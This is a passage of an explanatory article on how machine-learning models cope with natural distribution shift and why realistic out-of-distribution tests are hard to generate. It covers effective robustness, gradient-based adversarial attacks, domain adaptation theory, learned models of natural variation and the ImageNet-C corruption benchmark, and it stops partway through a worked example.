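# Natural Robustness to Distribution Shift, and Why Realistic Out-of-Distribution Tests Are Hard to Generate Automatically

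## What natural robustness is and how it is measured

Natural robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working when its inputs change for ordinary reasons, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or snow covering a street that the developers photographed in summer. These changes can make a model fail even though nobody designed them to. Developers usually measure a model in one setting and other people then rely on it in another, so the practical concern is how well the measured performance predicts performance in the new setting.

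### Training, testing and the assumption of one distribution

To build an image classifier, developers collect photographs labelled with what they show ("kettle", "bicycle"), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The *training distribution* is the range of inputs from which the training data came, along with how often each kind of input occurs. Developers keep some labelled photographs out of training as a test set, and the model's test accuracy is the share of these that it labels correctly.

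Test accuracy can forecast accuracy on future inputs for the same reason that an opinion poll can forecast a vote, because both measure a random sample. The forecast assumes that the test photographs and all future inputs are independent random draws from one distribution, or "independent and identically distributed" (IID). If that assumption holds and the true accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 10,000 test photographs has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or only 0.3 percentage points.

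The data a model encounters in use rarely has the same distribution as its training data. In a lecture at MIT in 2024, the computer scientist Sara Beery called the equality of training and test distributions "never true in the real world". Even a collection of billions of images goes out of date as the world changes. For example, a manufacturer updates the cameras on its mapping cars, or a rare category becomes common. Standard testing hides the problem. As Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same pool of samples as the training set, so the test omits anything missing from that pool. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), most benchmarks for models that handle both images and text still use everyday photographs and short captions much like the training data.

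Suppose a developer builds an app that recognises household objects. She trains the model on photographs from shops' websites, where kettles are centred and well lit against a white background. Her test set comes from the same websites, and the model labels 95% of it correctly. Users then photograph kettles with their phones in dim kitchens, at an angle, half hidden by a toaster. A person would still recognise the kettles. But in the training photographs, the shape of a kettle always appeared with a white background and studio light, and nothing in the training procedure forced the model to rely on the shape alone. Its accuracy on phone pictures might be 90% or 50%. Testing it on another million shop photographs would not show which, because that would only give a more precise estimate of its accuracy on shop photographs.

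*Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start* (2026) describes a recogniser for milling tools, the rotating cutters used in metalwork. The developers trained it on clean catalogue pictures, and less than half of the improvement from training carried over to real photographs. One approach that ranked near the top on the catalogue did worse in the field than a baseline with no training on the tools. The two field sets had only 45 and 52 images, too few to rank the leading approaches. Still, the developers attributed the poor field results to the change in images rather than to a lack of model capacity, and the two fixes that helped most, removing colour and consulting the order sheet, did not alter the model.

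Here *x* is an input and *y* is its correct answer. The training data follow a distribution $p_0(x, y)$, and the data in use follow another, $p^*(x, y)$. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the two. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one that is absent from, or very rare in, a given model's training distribution, so whether an input is OOD depends on the model. A dim phone picture is OOD for the shop-photograph model but ordinary for one trained on phone pictures.

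Since $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, a shift may change which inputs turn up, which answer is right for a given input, or both. In the kettle example only the inputs change, because a kettle in bad light is still a kettle. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, describes the standard remedy, which is to weight each labelled training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Examples typical of the new setting then count for more, and the weighted average estimates accuracy there without any new labels. But where the two distributions barely overlap, a few examples get very large weights and the estimate becomes highly variable. Where the old data contain nothing like the new inputs, the method has no examples to weight. It also assumes that the right answers have stayed the same, which nobody can check without labels from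 the new setting. The answers can change even when the inputs look familiar. For example, wording that once marked an email as a genuine bank notice may now mark it as a fraud.

### Natural shifts, corruptions and attacks

Three kinds of change go under the name of robustness testing, and people often run them together.

A *natural shift* is a shift found in unmodified data from the world, such as the phone pictures. A *corruption* is a programmed degradation of an input, such as blur, grainy noise or simulated fog added to an existing photograph. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Beery's lecture includes the standard example, a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels correctly with 91% confidence. When a faint pattern is added to the photograph, the classifier gives a quite different answer, though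 a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The pattern looks like random noise, but a program computed it to fool that particular classifier.

An adversarial example requires an opponent who changes an input to make a model fail. A synthetic corruption, such as added fog, requires only a tester to run code that changes the image in the same way whichever classifier is being tested. Natural shift requires neither an opponent nor a tester.

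Researchers define natural robustness in different ways. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) classify by intent, separating deliberate attempts to cause wrong behaviour from noise, blur, poor lighting, worn sensors and distribution shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) classify by where the image came from. They count only data sets of unmodified images as natural, and group corruptions with adversarial examples as *synthetic shifts*, made by altering existing images to test a model. Under this definition, a photograph taken in real fog is a natural shift, while a sunny photograph with haze added by a program is synthetic. The stricter definition is better for studying whether program-generated tests can replace real-world data, because the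 looser one already counts program-made corruptions as natural.

Owotogbe and colleagues stress that robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to another. Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found that success on synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of success on natural ones.

### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Researchers must settle two things before they can measure robustness, which Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is the aspect of performance that should hold steady. For a filter that lets only harmless videos through to children, it is the share of passed videos that are harmless. For a system that spots shoplifters, a shop may care more about the share of thieves it catches. The second is the change that the system has to withstand.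 Image classification researchers mostly use plain accuracy for the first and one named shifted test set for the second, and the definitions that follow do the same.

A model *f* has accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ on the shifted one. A drop from $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ to $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ can be attributed to the model only if the shifted images are correctly labeled and no harder in themselves. Taori and colleagues therefore used natural test sets that people had checked thoroughly. For one of these sets, there was direct evidence that humans do about equally well on the ordinary and shifted images.

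In their paper, model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Ranking the models by shifted accuracy favors B, even though it lost 14 points to the shift and A lost only 5. B still leads by one point on the shifted pictures because its general accuracy was ten points higher to begin with.

Looking at the loss alone does not quite work either, because the loss that one should expect depends on where a model starts. Among ordinary classifiers, higher accuracy on the standard test tends to bring higher accuracy on the shifted test, along a fairly regular curve. Taori and colleagues use that curve as the yardstick. They write $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with standard accuracy *x* would be expected to reach, and define the *effective robustness* of a model as whatever it achieves beyond that:

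$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

To find β, they take models that nobody designed for robustness and that had only the standard training data, plot shifted against ordinary accuracy, and fit a straight line. They fit it on the logit scale, where an accuracy *x* becomes $\ln(x/(1-x))$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The scale stretches out the top end, which is sensible, because going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and going from 50% to 51% hardly touches them. Transformed back into ordinary percentages, the line reads

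$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where *w* and *b* are the fitted slope and intercept and expit undoes the logit.

The example has no fitted line, so we assume a simple one in which the shift multiplies every ordinary model's odds of a correct answer by 0.6 (*w* = 1 and *b* = ln 0.6). Model A has odds of 4 to 1 on the ordinary test, so the baseline predicts 2.4 to 1 on the shifted test, or 70.6% accuracy. Model B has odds of 9 to 1 on the ordinary test, so the baseline predicts 5.4 to 1, or 84.4%.

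| | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Loss | Baseline β | Effective robustness ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 70.6% | +4.4 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 84.4% | −8.4 points |

The exact figures depend on the invented baseline, but A ranks above B on any baseline that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%.

None of this makes A the better purchase. Someone who needs a classifier for the shifted pictures and nothing else should take B, by a point. Effective robustness is a tool for researchers who want to know whether a technique does something about shift in particular, or just makes models better all round. And a technique can raise it in a useless way. Imagine that an engineer had produced A by applying some robustness method to B. Effective robustness would have climbed from −8.4 to +4.4, an apparent triumph, while accuracy fell on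 both tests. To catch this, Taori and colleagues add a second quantity, *relative robustness*, which compares a treated model *f′* with the untreated model *f* it came from:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Here it is 75 − 76, or −1 point. They ask a useful method to show gains on both measures.

Effective robustness depends on which test counts as ordinary. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs with captions. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the test was drawn from YFCC. This happens because a model scores lower on an ordinary test that does not match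 its training data. The lower score produces a lower baseline, which the model then beats without being unusually robust. Shi and colleagues correct for this by predicting shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each training set. On CIFAR-10.2, a shifted test of small pictures, the correction reduced the apparent advantage of ImageNet models from an average of 3.9 points to 0.6. It also shrank the advantages that earlier work had reported for CLIP, a well-known type of model trained on images with captions. The correction requires knowing what the models were trained on, which developers of most large language models do not publish, so an outsider can hardly tell which test counts as ordinary for those models.

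### Why safety researchers treat this as their problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists robustness to distributional change among its core problems because the same gap appears in systems whose mistakes do more harm than mislabelling a kettle, and because the failures tend to go unnoticed. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. A wrong diagnosis made with high confidence may never reach a human reviewer. Some systems also use a trained model as a safety check, for instance to decide whether a route is clear, and the check can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the system it is meant to guard. The paper's two goals for a model in a new setting are therefore that it often performs well and that it detects when it is performing badly. In use there are few labels or none, so developers cannot compute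 $\mathrm{acc}_2$ directly.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut makes a more general version of the argument. Developers presumably would not have released a system unless it behaved acceptably in training, so if it then does harm in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. One of his examples is a pneumonia detector that did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen X-rays from its own. Another is a self-driving car that could not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, a failure that US investigators found had contributed to a collision. Plaut names several exceptions, including faults that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, and harm that may arise from interactions between systems that each behave well alone. The argument still covers many cases, even that of a system that behaves well only under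 supervision, since the move to unsupervised use is itself a shift.

More training data will not remove the difficulty entirely. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so no method can determine which is right from that data alone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a shift does not always cause a failure; the outcome depends on which features changed and whether the system's safe behaviour relied on them. Lohn tested image and speech models and found that performance declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of humans. The popular picture of AI systems as reliable up to some point and useless beyond it is therefore exaggerated. A gradual decline still complicates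 certification, because aviation standards tolerate failure rates ranging from one per thousand hours down to one per billion hours for the most critical functions, and those rates have to hold where the aircraft actually flies. The European Union's AI Act also requires an "appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems, but Tamponi and colleagues criticize it for giving no metric or threshold.

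So developers need to test for conditions that their own data do not contain. For attacks, a program can do much of the work. It takes a model, an input and a set of permitted alterations, and searches for an alteration that makes the model fail. For natural shifts, the dependable method has been to collect new data, which is slow and expensive. Taori and colleagues asked in 2020 whether synthetic tests could replace it. Can a program also generate realistic, correctly labeled pictures of the dim kitchens before release?

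## Why attacks can be searched for automatically and natural shifts cannot

A program that searches for attacks does much the same work as training, with the goal reversed. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model, together written θ, to make the *loss* small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. An attack leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

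$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where δ is the change to the input and *S* is the *perturbation set*, the defined set of changes that the attack may choose from. For images, *S* usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than some small amount ε. Researchers call this a ball around the original image.

### How the search works

A linear model with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its weights be *w* = (2, −1, 3), and let it answer "yes" whenever the weighted sum of the inputs is positive. For *x* = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1, so the answer is "yes". An attacker who may move each coordinate by up to ε can reduce the score most by lowering the first, raising the second and lowering the third, each by ε. The score then falls by 2ε + ε + 3ε = 6ε, and the answer flips once ε exceeds 1.1/6, or about 0.18.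 With ε = 0.2, for example, the input becomes (0.3, 0.4, −0.1) and the score −0.1. Since no permitted change to this model's input can lower the score by more than 6ε, no attack works when ε is below 0.18.

Random changes are much less likely to flip the answer. Of the eight ways to move each of the three coordinates up or down by 0.2, only one flips it. The gap between the worst change and a random one grows quickly with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight had size 1, changing each value by ε would move the score by 150,528ε in the worst case, but typically by only about 388ε if the signs were random, because 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. An attack can therefore succeed with changes that would be far too small to matter if they were random.

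In a linear model the best direction is the same everywhere, so one step is enough. In a neural network it varies from point to point. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes small steps and recalculates after each:

1. Start from a random point inside the permitted set around *x*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss.
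3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss levels off, then restart from another random point and keep the worst result.

As a formula, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

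where Π is the pulling back in step 4. (The attack climbs, despite its name. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) In the three-number example, with ε = 0.15, α = 0.05 and a start at *x* itself, the score goes from 1.1 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The fourth step runs into the limit, and the attack fails, as it should.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using the same gradient information would do little better. They then trained models on the images that the attack produced, which amounts to solving

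$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best classifier of handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested. Its classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%.

### What fog and hospitals do not supply

A tester can search for attacks automatically for three reasons. The set *S* has a one-line definition, and a program can check whether an image belongs to it. The altered image keeps the original photograph's label, because the change is too small to alter what the photograph shows. And the loss varies smoothly enough with the pixel values that its gradient can guide the search towards images the model gets wrong.

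Suppose the tester asks instead for "the same street in fog". Fog changes most pixels by a large amount, so the small ball does not contain the foggy picture. Enlarging the ball does not help, because it lets in images that have no correct label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the ball around every photograph contains the same plain grey rectangle. Nothing in the formula would steer a search towards foggy streets and away from grey rectangles and static. The original label may also no longer apply, since thick fog can hide the pedestrian the model is supposed to find.

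"The same tissue at another hospital" is harder still. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, work with Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of cell images in which colours and stain patterns differ from hospital to hospital. They suppose that a function $G(x, e)$ turns an underlying cell sample *x* into the image that hospital *e* would record, and seek the model whose error at the worst hospital is lowest. This has the same form as the attack problem, with a maximum over hospitals in place of a maximum over pixel changes, but the maximum runs over all possible hospitals and the data come from only a few. Robey et al. warn that for many problems it may be impossible to write down a simple formula for *G*. *G* is still unknown in general, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists among the obstacles to the approach.

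Robey and colleagues also have to assume that the labels still hold after the shift. This is reasonable for stains, since the dye does not affect whether a cluster of cells contains a tumour. The assumption would fail if pathologists at the new hospital used different criteria to separate benign from malignant. Someone also has to describe hospitals by numbers before a program can compute a gradient, because "hospital" is not a quantity that it can increase by 0.05.

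### What the training data leave undecided

Training data can fit several rules that disagree on other inputs, as Plaut's coffee-making robot illustrates, and a better formula for fog would not remove this limit. Suppose that 40% of the inputs in use fall in a region that the training data never reach. The model labels that whole region correctly under one rule and incorrectly under another that fits the training data equally well, so its accuracy in use differs by 40 points between the two cases. A tester who has only the training data must report the same figure for both, and that figure must be wrong by at least 20 points in at least one of them.

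Unlabelled inputs from the new setting are not enough on their own to determine a model's accuracy there. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this even for a tester who knows the old distribution completely, labels included, and knows exactly how often each input occurs in the new setting. The tester can work out an arbitrary model's new accuracy only if those facts, together with any assumptions about the shift, already determine how the labels depend on the inputs in the new setting. Estimating a model's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model.

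A made-up example shows how the same unlabelled data can fit two different error rates. At the old hospital, half the patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on 90% of the X-rays of ill patients and 30% of the others, and the model diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray has a shadow. It is wrong 20% of the time. At the new hospital, the share of X-rays with a shadow rises from 60% to 78%. If this is because 80% of the patients there are ill, and shadows are as common as before within each group, the model's error falls to 14%. If instead a shadow still means a 75% chance of pneumonia and a clear X-ray still means a 12.5% chance, the error rises to about 22%. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in the two cases, so the tester cannot tell from them which error to report. Garg and colleagues prove the same point with overlapping bell curves.

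They also offer a method that often works. On labelled data from the old setting, it sets a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate. It then predicts that the error rate in the new setting will equal the share of new inputs below the same threshold. Across corruptions, newly collected test sets and other shifts, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The theorem therefore does not rule out useful estimates, provided that the shift is of a kind that suits the method. The method also needs the phone pictures from the dim kitchens, though not their labels, and a developer may not have those pictures before release.

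The best-known guarantee in this area has the same requirement. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error of a two-way classifier *h* in a new setting. Leaving out an allowance for finite samples, the bound is

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

The term *d* measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers of the chosen type can change from the old setting to the new one. A tester can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, roughly by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better that classifier does, the larger *d* is. The term λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type reaches on both settings. With an old error of 5%, *d* = 0.3 and λ = 0.04, the new error is at most 5 + 15 + 4 = 24%. But computing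 *d* requires inputs from the new setting, and computing λ also requires their labels. In practice people assume that λ is small.

Even a mild shift can require such assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that have labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one. They proved that even when the right answer for each input stays the same, success is not guaranteed unless the two sets of inputs are similar and some available classifier does well on both. Reweighting, the remedy described earlier, offers no guarantee either, because it can greatly improve the result on one problem and ruin it on another that looks identical to the learner. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without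 limit as the range of possible inputs grows, though most of it can be unlabelled.

These theorems describe the worst case, and real shifts are rarely as bad as the cases in their proofs. Fog, for example, does not reverse the meaning of road signs. The theorems do rule out a test generator that works without assumptions about the shift, so the practical problem is where a program could get good assumptions.

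### Searching over distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* is an attempt to keep the attacker's method and apply it to whole distributions. The tester, or the training program, looks for the worst distribution *Q* within some distance ρ of the training distribution *P*:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

The distance *D* determines which shifts the ball contains. Some common choices, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to each input. Within such a ball, *Q* can make rare inputs common, but it cannot include inputs that have zero probability under *P*, such as foggy streets if *P* has none. Another choice, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the inputs must move to turn *P* into *Q*, so it allows new images. But if the program measures that movement in pixel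 values, the ball again includes the static and the grey rectangles, and it need not contain any realistic foggy streets.

A third version searches over mixtures of known sources. Robey and colleagues note that their problem takes this form when every new domain is a blend of the training domains. Suppose a model's error is 4%, 6% and 15% at three hospitals. The error on any blend is a weighted average of those figures, so the worst blend is the third hospital alone, at 15%. This is useful to a developer who worries that the mix of patients may change. But a fourth hospital with a new stain might have a 40% error, and no blend of the first three would reveal it.

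### Learning the set from examples

If nobody can write down the set of realistic changes, a program might learn it from examples of change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, one of which is an altered version of the other. They train a generator *g* that takes an image *x* and a short list of numbers *z*, and returns an altered image. The perturbation set becomes

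$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon \,\}$$

This is still a ball, but in the space of the numbers *z*, and the generator turns each point in it into an image. PGD can run there almost unchanged. Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained generator of their type will closely reproduce the altered images it was trained on, so the set covers the collected changes.

They tried the idea on CIFAR-10 with twelve programmed corruptions. The second-to-last column below covers three corruptions held out of training. The last column gives accuracy on the worst images found by searching the learned set, at the middle of three search radii.

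| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Unseen corruptions | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| On corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| Against the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

A second experiment used real changes in lighting, from about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions each. The task was to identify the material in each part of a scene. Under the worst lighting found at the largest radius, training against the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. But training on the photographs did better on ordinary changes of lighting, with 45.2% accuracy against 41.7%.

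Pairs are also hard to get. A photographer can leave a camera on a tripod and switch lamps, and a laboratory could put one slide through two scanners. Nobody can photograph the same moment of traffic in sunshine and in snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, drop the requirement. They collect a pile of sunny pictures and a pile of snowy ones, unlabelled and showing different scenes, and train an image-translation network to turn members of the first pile into plausible members of the second. The result is a *model of natural variation*, $G(x, \delta)$, in which δ is a handful of numbers that control, for example, how much snow falls. It takes the place of $x + \delta$ in the attack formula:

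$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, G(x,\delta), y)\Big]$$

where Δ is the range of permitted settings. The ordinary attack is the special case $G(x,\delta) = x + \delta$.

Training this way raised accuracy on bright photographs of house numbers from 30.5% to 70.9%, when the generator had seen bright images without labels and the classifier had been trained on labelled dark ones. The method depends on the generator's quality. On a shift in contrast, a generator stopped after ten training steps produced only noise and gave no benefit, while one trained for 4,000 steps helped considerably. For most shifts, drawing δ at random worked better than following the gradient with PGD, with or without picking out the hardest draws. Random search loses little when there are only two to eight numbers to explore, instead of 150,528.

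The 2021 work on hospitals builds on this by training the generator on data from the available hospitals and requiring the classifier to give the same answer before and after translation. Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods on their benchmarks, which include the cell images. Learned models evidently capture some real variation, but Robey and colleagues concede in the 2020 paper that a learned model is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately.

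Searching such a generator for failures makes that worry more serious. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) trained an image generator both to produce realistic pictures and to fool a particular classifier. When it trained on both goals from the start, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards fooling the classifier made the pictures less realistic. Training for realism first reduced the conflict but did not end it. Paid judges then checked the labels, and they agreed with the generator's intended label for 80% of the handwritten digits that fooled one classifier. When asked to pick the generated image out of ten, the judges failed about half the time, whereas they would have failed 90% of the time if the generated images had been indistinguishable from real ones. Labels that were free inside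 the small ball therefore cost money here, and a program that searches for a classifier's failures tends to find pictures that the generator got wrong.

### Whether a generator must already contain the shift

There is a more general argument that automatic tests for natural shift are impossible. A program that produces correctly labelled pictures of streets in fog must contain some model of how fog changes the appearance of streets. Either somebody programmed the optics or the program learned from pictures of fog. In both cases the developer could use the same program to make training data, and a fog test would then be in-distribution. Only the shifts that the program cannot produce would remain out-of-distribution, and it cannot test for those.

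A program cannot sample what it has no model of, but it doesn't follow that automatic tests are useless. A developer who could have trained on generated fog may not have done so, and testing the current model on it is still informative. Two other replies challenge the argument more directly.

Known factors can combine into inputs that nobody has collected. Ten factors, such as fog, darkness and a dirty lens, with five settings each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. A program that has learned each factor separately can produce all of them. Robey and colleagues learned two models of variation from separate data, ran images through both, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.2% on house numbers that combined high brightness with high contrast, and from 8.4% to 23.2% on photographs that combined a change in contrast with fog, although no image used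 to train the models of variation showed both changes. They also tested a single factor at a more extreme setting. A generator whose training images of traffic signs included only light snow helped a classifier reach 70.7% under the heaviest snow, compared with 60.9% for a classifier trained on labelled pictures of light snow.

These results are good evidence that a generator can generalize beyond its training examples, but weaker evidence that it can do so for real weather. The researchers made the combined photographs by applying two programmed effects in a row, which is nearly what their generator does. The snow data set shows the same photograph at every level of snow, so its snow must be programmed too. Real factors interact. For example, headlights in fog at night produce a bright halo that doesn't appear in pictures of foggy days or clear nights. A program that combines known factors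 will also never produce a factor that nobody listed.

The other reply is that the generator may have been trained on more varied data than the model under test. A sign classifier trained on pictures from one sunny city has no examples of fog, but a generator trained on pictures from everywhere has many, so it can produce tests that are new to the classifier. Robey and colleagues also found some support for this. They learned a change in brightness from one collection of traffic signs and used it to train a classifier on another, which raised accuracy on darkened signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. In a separate experiment, they learned corruptions from ten categories of ImageNet photographs and applied them to fifty others. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightened images and from 8.7% to 24.6% on foggy ones, though a simpler method that mixes stock image effects reached 29.1% on fog.

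This second reply seems the stronger of the two, and it has grown stronger as image generators, and world models that predict what a camera would show next, now train on far more data than any hospital or carmaker holds. The original argument largely fails for a narrow model. It holds up better for the largest general models, whose own training data may cover nearly everything in the generator's. Even for a narrow model, someone still had to photograph fog for the generator's training data. The generator lets many developers reuse that work, but they need at least some real pictures from their own roads to check whether the generated fog looks like the fog there and how often such fog occurs.

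### What attack testing leaves open

It would be unfair to expect tests of natural shifts to prove robustness, because attack testing does not prove it either. When PGD finds no successful attack on a neural network, the search may have missed one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their 100,000 restarts may have missed isolated points with much higher loss. Dunn and colleagues recount that many early defences looked promising until somebody devised a better attack. One such defence, DefenseGAN, used an image generator to clean up suspicious inputs, and a later method broke it by searching over the generator's own outputs.

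For some small models, researchers can prove that no attack exists within the ball, but the proof does not cover inputs outside it. Dunn and colleagues generated new digits instead of slightly altering old ones, and these fooled digit classifiers that had such proofs for most test images.

Real attackers have even less reason to stay within the perturbation ball. Gilmer's slides, *The Robustness Problem*, describe pirates who got films past YouTube's copyright bots by hiding them inside 360-degree videos. Others fooled Tumblr's censorship bots with pictures of owls. Neither trick required a gradient, and no researcher would have included either one in a perturbation set beforehand. Testing against such attackers involves the same open-ended list of possibilities as testing against changes in the weather.

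Gilmer goes further and doubts that the search inside the ball measures anything useful. An adversarial example is just the model's nearest error, and any model that makes errors has one. On his figures, if 1% of random changes of length 79 cause a mistake and the boundary between answers is roughly flat, there must be an adversarial example at a distance of only about 0.5. By the square-root arithmetic from the linear example, a random change of length 79 spread over 150,528 values typically moves the input only about 79/388 = 0.2 in the direction of the boundary. One change in a hundred moves it at least 2.3 times as far, which puts the boundary about 0.47 away. Gilmer concludes that researchers should stop defending against the nearest error and study robustness to distribution shift.

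That understates the value of attack testing where a real opponent can alter pixels. Despite these objections, attack testing also has the advantage that its failures are easy to verify. When PGD finds a small change that flips the answer, the failure is beyond dispute, since anyone can see that both pictures show the same kettle. When a model fails on a generated picture of a kettle in a dim kitchen, someone still has to check that the picture shows a kettle and that a phone could have taken it.

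## Controlled tests with programmed corruptions

The most automatic test of ordinary degradation requires no search. A tester takes labelled photographs, runs each one through a fixed program that adds blur or fog, and measures the model's accuracy again. A blurred kettle is still a kettle, so the altered photograph keeps its label and the tester doesn't need to collect new data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned this method into a standard test called ImageNet-C, which consists of altered copies of ImageNet's test photographs.

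### How ImageNet-C works

The test has 15 corruptions in four groups. Three add grainy noise like that from low light or bit errors. Four blur the picture as an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a zooming camera would. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital group has changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption comes at five severities, so every photograph yields 75 altered copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could; for example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud.

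The attack formula looks for the worst permitted change. ImageNet-C measures an average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Here *c* is a corruption drawn from the set *C*, and the formula gives the share of corrupted pictures that the classifier *f* labels correctly. Ideally, each corruption would be drawn as often as it occurs in the world, but the actual score weights all 15 equally, even though fog affects a car's camera far more often than frosted glass does. The score can be used to rank models, but not to predict their accuracy on any particular road.

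Some corruptions are also harder than others. To make them comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

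This example uses two corruptions and invented error rates to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model gets 20% of clean photographs wrong and the baseline gets 40% wrong.

| | Error at severities 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Model, fog | 40, 52, 64, 76, 88% | 320 |
| Baseline, fog | 55, 70, 85, 93, 97% | 400 |
| Model, brightness | 22, 24, 28, 32, 34% | 140 |
| Baseline, brightness | 42, 45, 50, 55, 58% | 250 |

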